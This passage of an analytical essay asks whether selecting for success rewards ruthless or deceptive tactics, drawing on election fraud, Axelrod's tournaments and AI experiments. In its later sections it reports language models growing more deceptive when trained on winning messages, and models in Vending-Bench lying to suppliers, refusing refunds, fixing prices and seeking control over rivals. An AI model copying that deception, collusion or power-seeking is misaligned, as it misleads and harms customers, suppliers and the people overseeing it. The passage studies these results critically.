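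Six days after the vote, officials in the town of Alice amended the return from a ballot box known as Box 13, adding about 200 votes for Johnson. People who saw the list of voters said the extra names were all in the same ink and handwriting. The election judge, Luis Salas, admitted decades later that he had certified false votes. Caro tracked him down, read his unpublished memoir and concluded that Johnson had stolen the election.

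The evidence that fraud caused Johnson's victory is unusually good. Caro can show that particular people committed a particular fraud, and the false votes outnumbered the margin of victory, so Johnson would have lost without them if everything else had stayed the same. No statistical study of elections can support such a definite conclusion about one candidate. The fraud also put Johnson in a position to gain higher office, and he went on to lead the Senate and became president in 1963.

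But this case can't show whether winners committed fraud more often than losers, because that also depends on what their rivals did. Caro portrays Stevenson as a man of integrity. Critics reply that Stevenson had benefited from the same South Texas political bosses in earlier elections, and Robert Dallek, another Johnson biographer, argued that Stevenson's supporters also stole votes in 1948. Johnson had himself lost a Senate race by 1,311 votes in 1941, after the other side changed late returns. According to Caro, Johnson's side had bought votes in that race.

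These two contests had four leading candidacies. If the critics are right about Stevenson, all four involved fraud, and fraud's lift is exactly 1, even though it decided both results. If Stevenson's campaign was clean, three of the four candidacies and both of the wins involved fraud, which gives a lift of 1.3. The difference depends entirely on the conduct of Stevenson, who lost and whom far fewer people have studied.

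Candidates who stole votes and still lost rarely get a multi-volume biography. Presidential biographies could show how often presidents cheated, but testing whether they cheated more than the candidates they defeated would require comparable biographies of those candidates.

### When success is power

Johnson won a Senate seat, the surviving states of Europe gained territory, and successful revolutionaries took over governments. In each case, the success was itself a gain in power, so the fact that these winners gained power is very weak evidence that successful plans are more power-seeking than ordinary ones.

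If a tactic is just another name for winning, every winner has it and no loser does, so its lift is 1/q, the highest possible, where q is the share of contenders who win. In India's 2024 election, "gaining a seat in parliament" therefore had a lift of about 15, whatever the candidates were like. Similarly, if 25 of Tilly's states occupy land that once belonged to 500, they must on average hold 20 times as much of it, even if they acquired all their new land by marriage.

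Removing a dictator requires taking some power, so only power beyond what the task needs should count against a movement. This depends on what its leaders do next. Leaders who form a government and then cancel elections have taken more than they needed, unlike those who leave office after losing one. Chenoweth and Stephan found that countries were more likely to become lasting democracies after successful nonviolent campaigns than after successful violent ones. This suggests that violence and excess power go together among successful revolutions, though countries where peaceful protest can win may have had better prospects for democracy to begin with.

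Researchers can also study goals that don't involve gaining office or territory, such as Gamson's new advantages. A group can win higher wages or a new law and leave its opponents in charge. In Gamson's data, groups that tried to replace their opponents rarely won anything, so this kind of power-seeking had a lift well below 1. But replacing an employer or a government is much harder than getting a concession from one, so these groups might have failed because of what they wanted rather than how they pursued it. A fair test would compare groups that wanted the same concession, some of which also tried to gain control over the people who could grant it.

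## Strategy tournaments and AI models trained on their own successes

The organiser of a computer tournament has a copy of every program that entered, whereas historians can't list every protest group that failed. Researchers who experiment on language models also have a complete record, because they generate all the attempts themselves. Both can calculate a tactic's lift without worrying about missing failures, and they can run the contest again with one rule changed.

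### Nice strategies in Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known tournaments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, with 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, but both players earn less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

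Repeating the game lets players respond to each other. A strategy called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Suppose that 10% of the players in a large field use tit for tat, the rest always defect, and each match lasts 200 rounds. A tit-for-tat player gets 600 points against another tit-for-tat player and 199 against a defector, an average of 239. A defector gets 204 points against tit for tat and 200 against another defector, an average of about 200. Tit for tat comes out well ahead, although it never outscores its opponent in a match. If matches lasted six rounds or fewer, the defectors would come out ahead.

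A strategy is *nice* if it is never the first to defect, though it may retaliate. Defecting first is the closest thing in this game to a ruthless tactic, but the comparison is loose. The players can't talk, so they can't lie or make explicit threats, and the rules allow them to defect.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play this game against one another for the highest total score. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the scores from his first tournament, which had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random. Tit for tat won, and the eight nice programs took the first eight places. Nice programs were 53% of the field and 100% of the top eight, a lift of 1.9, which is the highest possible for a trait that common.

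Axelrod's second tournament had 62 entries, again with a random program added. The entrants ranged from professors to a ten-year-old hobbyist, and all had received a report on the first tournament. Tit for tat won again. Thirty-nine entries were nice, or 62% of the field. Nice entries took 14 of the top 15 places (93%, or 1.5 times their share of the field) and one of the bottom 15.

Defecting first did badly in this field. Programs that could defect first made up 38% of all entries, 7% of the top 15 and 93% of the bottom 15. If the tactic had been a gamble, these programs would have been common at both ends of the ranking.

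Some entrants had concluded from the report that other programs would be forgiving and therefore easy to exploit. Tranquilizer, the entry that came closest to deception, usually cooperated for the first dozen or two dozen rounds. It then defected without provocation, and did so more often if the opponent let it. It finished 27th. Tester, which defected in the first round to see whether the opponent would retaliate, finished 46th. Both gained points from the more forgiving programs but lost more when the others retaliated. The only successful exploiter, a program by Paul Harrington, came eighth.

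Some programs made random choices, so the result of a single tournament could be a fluke. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Nice programs together won about 97%, and Harrington's won 2%. Axelrod's result for niceness was therefore very secure, but tit for tat's own victory was partly luck.

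Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. In each generation, a program's share of the field grew or shrank according to its score. Harrington's program did well for about 200 generations, while there were still weak programs to exploit. As those died out, it declined, and by the thousandth generation it had disappeared. Selecting once for success would have kept Harrington's program, but repeated selection removed it because each round also changed its opponents.

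### When betrayal pays

The advantage of niceness depends on what counts as success. Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs in Axelrod's first tournament by the number of opponents they outscored instead of by total points. Tit for tat came last because it outscored none. Two of the top four programs were nice, about the same proportion as in the whole field. In a larger 2004 tournament with 223 entries, programs that outscored more opponents tended to get fewer points (a correlation of −0.45).

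Trade resembles a contest for points, because both sides can profit from a deal. Elections are more like a contest for wins, because candidates only need to beat their rivals. Axelrod's result is therefore better evidence about business partners than about the Indian candidates or Lyndon Johnson.

The tournament format affects the success of nice programs as a group less than it affects the success of tit for tat. When Rapoport and colleagues split the first tournament into groups, with the group winners going through to a final, one of the eight nice programs still won in 99.7% of the possible tournaments, but tit for tat won in only 11%. Its original victory had depended largely on how two programs that weren't nice happened to treat the others.

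*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) is the most extensive test of the rules. The researchers took 195 strategies, mostly from published research, and ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with between 3 and 195 strategies chosen at random. Some tournaments had *noise*, a chance that a player's move would be flipped. In others, each round had some chance of being the last. The main analysis covers tournaments in which these chances were at most 10%. The table gives the correlation between how often a strategy cooperated and how high it finished.

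| Type of tournament | Correlation between cooperating more and finishing higher |
|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | 0.32 |
| Random ending, no noise | 0.06 |
| Fixed length, noise | −0.30 |
| Random ending and noise | −0.60 |

Random endings make some matches short, so players have less time to benefit from cooperation or be hurt by retaliation. When each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the average match lasts ten rounds. Noise flips some moves at random, which can make an accident look like a betrayal. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one move gets flipped, they take turns punishing each other, and only another accident can stop them.

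A little noise changes the result. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with 1% of moves flipped, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, less than average, while tit for tat cooperated 70% and fell below tenth place. This test is a little unfair to Axelrod's entrants, who would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected noise.

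But a strategy can cooperate less without betraying first. A nice strategy that never forgives will defect for the rest of a match after one accidental defection, so some of the uncooperative strategies that do well with noise may never intend to defect first. In all four types of tournament, strategies that kept cooperating after an opponent had betrayed them tended to finish lower. The negative correlations are therefore partly evidence that retaliation works, and few people would call retaliation ruthless.

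Two of the strategies tested by Glynatsi and colleagues are better examples of planned betrayal. BackStabber and DoubleCrosser have access to the match length and defect in the last two rounds, when the opponent has almost no time to respond. Both ranked in the top 15 in tournaments with matches of fixed length, with or without noise, but neither did when matches ended at random. The same reasoning applies to a contractor on a final job or an executive about to retire.

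None of these comparisons includes reputation. The programs in Axelrod's second tournament received information only about the current match, so if a program had cheated fifty opponents, the next one had no record of it. If programs received their opponents' histories, they could defect against past cheaters from the start, which should make betrayal less profitable. Most human careers depend on reputation to some extent, so the tournaments may overstate how well exploiters would do among people who know one another. They may be more accurate for anonymous sales.

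### Winners that exploit the weak

The field in Axelrod's second tournament was unusually cooperative because entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many wrote something similar. Knight and colleagues tested how much this mattered by adding programs from a modern collection of 209 strategies. Tit for tat still won 85% of the possible tournaments with one added program and 75% with four. But with all 209 added, for a field of 272, tit for tat wasn't in the top 16, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's variant, came 16th.

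Researchers had produced most of the top-ranked strategies by automated trial and error against a large set of opponents, keeping whatever scored well. The winner cooperated 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the whole field, and the rest of the top 16 also cooperated more than average. These 16 strategies cooperated strongly with one another but not with lower-ranked opponents, and the researchers think exploiting weak opponents contributed to their success.

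Someone who measured only the rate of cooperation would therefore be misled into thinking that selection had made the field kinder. Similarly, a bank that treats its corporate clients well but threatens its poorest borrowers would seem kind to anyone who surveyed only the corporate clients.

Strategies that tried to exploit every opponent did badly. Zero-determinant strategies can force an opponent's score into a fixed relationship with their own, and some use this to claim the larger share of any gains. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that these seldom reach the top because they try to exploit even strong opponents who would have been worth cooperating with. The tournament winners were more selective, and in most types of tournament they cooperated overall about as often as the average strategy.

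Automated training produced selective exploitation because it scored well against a fixed set of opponents. In Axelrod's simulated generations, the exploiter's victims disappeared, but a training program that supplies the same weak opponents every time lets the exploiter keep scoring against them. Developers usually train language models to please an audience that is fixed in the same way.

### Training a language model on its winning messages

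El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, directly tested whether a language model becomes more deceptive when it learns from its own successes. They had two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign messages for real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about real news articles. They told the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

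For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers then chose between them. Each reader was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing a character with a short biography. The researchers then trained the model to produce the message that most readers preferred, together with the reasoning it had written beforehand. Each task had 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

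A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the test messages for five kinds of harmful content. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training, and the ratio between the two.

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% (×1.6) | 2.28% | 2.41% (×1.1) |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 6.97% (×1.2) | 5.08% | 6.41% (×1.3) |
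| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% (×2.4) | 7.78% | 6.64% (×0.9) |
| Populist language in campaign messages | 26.69% | 30.01% (×1.1) | 23.02% | 24.45% (×1.1) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% (×1.1) | 0.98% | 1.24% (×1.3) |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but disinformation in Llama's posts fell, even though readers preferred the trained model's posts to the untrained model's 52.8% of the time. El and Zou tried a second training method, in which the model learned to predict the readers' comments as well as to write the winning messages. With this method, disinformation rose further in Qwen's posts, to 4.79%, and fell further in Llama's, to 5.53%.

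Only the first three rows are about deception, and their labels are broader than they sound. "Disinformation" means any number that isn't in the source. It includes a trained model's claim that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. It would also include a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, but not a lie without numbers. "Misrepresentation" is closer to what people ordinarily call deception. In El and Zou's example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

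Several of the changes are also small in absolute terms. The 57% increase in misrepresentation, from 0.91% to 1.43%, means about 15 pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9, which could easily be chance. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts to 41, is much harder to dismiss as chance.

### How much of the rise comes from the filter

Keeping one message out of two is a mild filter (q = 0.5), so it can at most double a behaviour's frequency, which is the 1/q ceiling on lift. If 1.66% of Qwen's posts contain an invented number, at most 3.3% of the winning posts can, and only if readers always choose the post with the invented number. If they choose it 60% of the time, about 2.0% of the winning posts contain one. The trained model invented numbers in 3.97% of its posts, which suggests that training amplified the behaviour more than the filter alone could.

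But the starting rate is uncertain. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time, the untrained Qwen model invented numbers in 2.70% of its posts. Its instructions don't mention the audience, so the difference between 1.66% and 2.70% is probably chance variation between two batches of posts. If the true starting rate is the average of the two, 2.2%, the increase is 1.8 times rather than 2.4 times, which is below the ceiling.

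Even so, the filter probably doesn't explain the whole increase, and training probably contributed to it. For the filter alone to produce a 1.8-fold increase, readers would have to prefer the post with the invented number about nine times in ten, yet they preferred the trained model's posts to the untrained model's only 55% of the time.

One possible reason is that the model learned to include more figures, rather than specifically to invent them. If readers like posts with specific figures, such posts will tend to win, and most of those winners will be accurate. A model that learns from them to include more figures will also get more figures wrong, so it could become less truthful by learning from honest successes. El and Zou's example of the bombing fits this explanation. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the model trained on winners gave the correct one, and the model that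 also learned from comments gave the wrong one.

El and Zou compare models before and after training, but don't report what share of the winning messages contained each behaviour. That share would help separate the effect of selecting winning messages from the effect of training on them. Comparing against a model trained on randomly chosen messages would also be useful, since any further training might make a model less careful.

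The result for Qwen's posts also didn't replicate with the second audience. Training on the winners slightly lowered disinformation, from 2.70% to 2.38%, although the method that used comments still raised it to 4.79%. Averaged over both models and both methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% with this audience and populist language by 19%, but disinformation in campaign messages didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. The effect of selecting for success on honesty therefore depended on the model, the task and the audience.

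### What human buyers preferred

El and Zou also tested whether real people would agree with the simulated buyers. Participants saw pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama model and one by a version trained on winners and comments, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56%), almost exactly the same proportion as the simulated buyers.

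El and Zou calculate that this would be very unlikely by chance, but they treat all 925 choices as independent. The true uncertainty is larger than they calculate because about 19 people judged each pair, so a few unusually good pitches could have raised the total.

This test shows that people liked the trained model's pitches, but it doesn't show that deception was the reason. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of that model's pitches as misrepresentation, which would be one or two of the 49, so nearly all of the advantage must have come from pitches with no detected misrepresentation. The Qwen results for sales support this conclusion. Misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after training on winners, but simulated buyers preferred the trained model's pitches only 50.1% of the time, so any added misrepresentation had almost no effect on sales.

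If so, the deception in this experiment was mostly a by-product, and a developer should be able to filter out the misleading pitches without losing many sales. But a developer who looked only at sales would have no reason to filter them out, so the model would keep writing them.

The experiment also resembles a single round of the prisoner's dilemma more than a repeated one, because the buyers never received the product. They couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it or warn anyone else. Real customers can, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. Their results are most relevant to messages that nobody checks, including much advertising and political campaigning.

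### Ethics and reward in text adventures

People increasingly use AI systems for tasks that take hundreds of steps, unlike a sales pitch, which takes one. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced an earlier test of longer tasks, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. It consists of 134 text adventures by human writers, with more than half a million scenes. The player picks from a list of actions, such as telling the truth or betraying an ally, and earns points for achieving goals in the story. A language model labelled the scenes for deception, physical harm, power-seeking and other behaviour, so the researchers could compare a player's score with what it did to get it.

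The researchers found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. Agents trained only to maximise points tended to make harmful choices. Language models that were also given moral instructions caused less harm but usually earned fewer points, and penalising the trained agents for harmful actions had a similar effect. The researchers concluded that agents could improve on both measures at once, so a high score did not necessarily depend on harmful choices.

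The benchmark scores each agent's harmful behaviour relative to that of a player who chooses at random. This is similar to a lift, since it compares what a successful player does with all the options on offer. But a writer chose those options, which aren't the ones people would think of themselves, and decided which to reward. If stories about ambitious courtiers reward treachery, an agent that betrays its allies has learned how those stories work. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents respond when treachery is rewarded than about how often it succeeds in real life.

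### Simulated vending businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has built a test in which rewards depend less on plot. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. The score is the average over five runs. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can affect one another's profits.

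The 2026 results allow a rough comparison of earnings with conduct. Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 also formed a cartel to fix prices.

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and so had an interest in it, though he was citing Andon Labs' own results.

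Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, was more honest than its predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, but less often, and that the company found no examples of the earlier deception. The fall in earnings looks like an alignment tax, the loss of success that comes from staying safe, though some of it may have had nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 also did worse at drawing floor plans from photographs in Blueprint-Bench 2, another of the company's tests, and honesty can't explain that result.

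The next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to the old tactics. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* classes this as power-seeking, and it clearly is, because controlling a rival's supplies goes well beyond stocking one's own machine. When Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to propose fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

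In a contest in the summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models started to coordinate their prices once they knew they would be competing for customers on the same busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 earned the most, with an average final balance of $11,182. Since the models colluded with one another, collusion alone can't explain why one of them earned more than the rest.

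Models that earned more behaved worse in some of these comparisons, but GPT-5.5 is a clear exception. The comparisons also cover only a few models, which differ in much more than honesty, and most of the badly behaved ones come from a single developer. Opus 4.6 may have earned more than Gemini 3 Pro because it forecast demand better, just as rich firms in the earlier example of market plans succeeded for reasons unrelated to their lies.

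Comparing runs by the same model would be more informative. If a model earned more in runs where it deceived or colluded more, differences in general ability between models couldn't be the reason. Andon Labs could also easily measure how common deception and collusion are in the best runs, since it can run a model as many times as it can afford to and read everything the model wrote.

### Whether instructions help

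The usual goal in Vending-Bench is to finish with as much money as possible, so it isn't surprising that models sometimes treat honesty as optional. Some may also suspect that the suppliers and customers aren't real. Telling models to deal honestly would test how much of their bad conduct comes from the way the task is set. Any resulting fall in a model's earnings would estimate how much money honesty costs it.

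The other experiments give mixed evidence on whether instructions help. Moral instructions reduced harm in the text adventures. In El and Zou's experiment, the models were instructed from the start to stay faithful to the source, but most rates of harmful content still rose. Every model had these instructions, so the experiment can't show how much worse the content would have been without them. It does show that an instruction may not be enough when training rewards only the reader's choice, because the winning message goes into the training data whether or not it followed the instruction.

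Developers can also refuse to train for some kinds of success. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Cartels as cooperation

The price cartels complicate the comparison with Axelrod's tournaments. Two sellers who agree on a high price are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where keeping to the price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. GPT-5.6 Sol defected when it sold below the minimum price it had suggested, but people buying drinks benefited.

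A nice strategy would keep to a price-fixing agreement as long as the other sellers did. If the tournaments are a guide, such strategies should do well in a market where the same few sellers meet every day, so cartels should be more common among the most profitable runs than among all runs. But price fixing is illegal in most countries, and customers pay higher prices because of it. The refiners who competed with Standard Oil repeatedly failed to maintain cartels because members cheated. AI sellers that had learned to cooperate reliably might be able to maintain them.

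The high lift of niceness in Axelrod's tournaments applies only to how the winners treated other players. The game leaves out anyone else the players might affect, such as customers, so the scores would be the same even if every point were taken from people outside the game.
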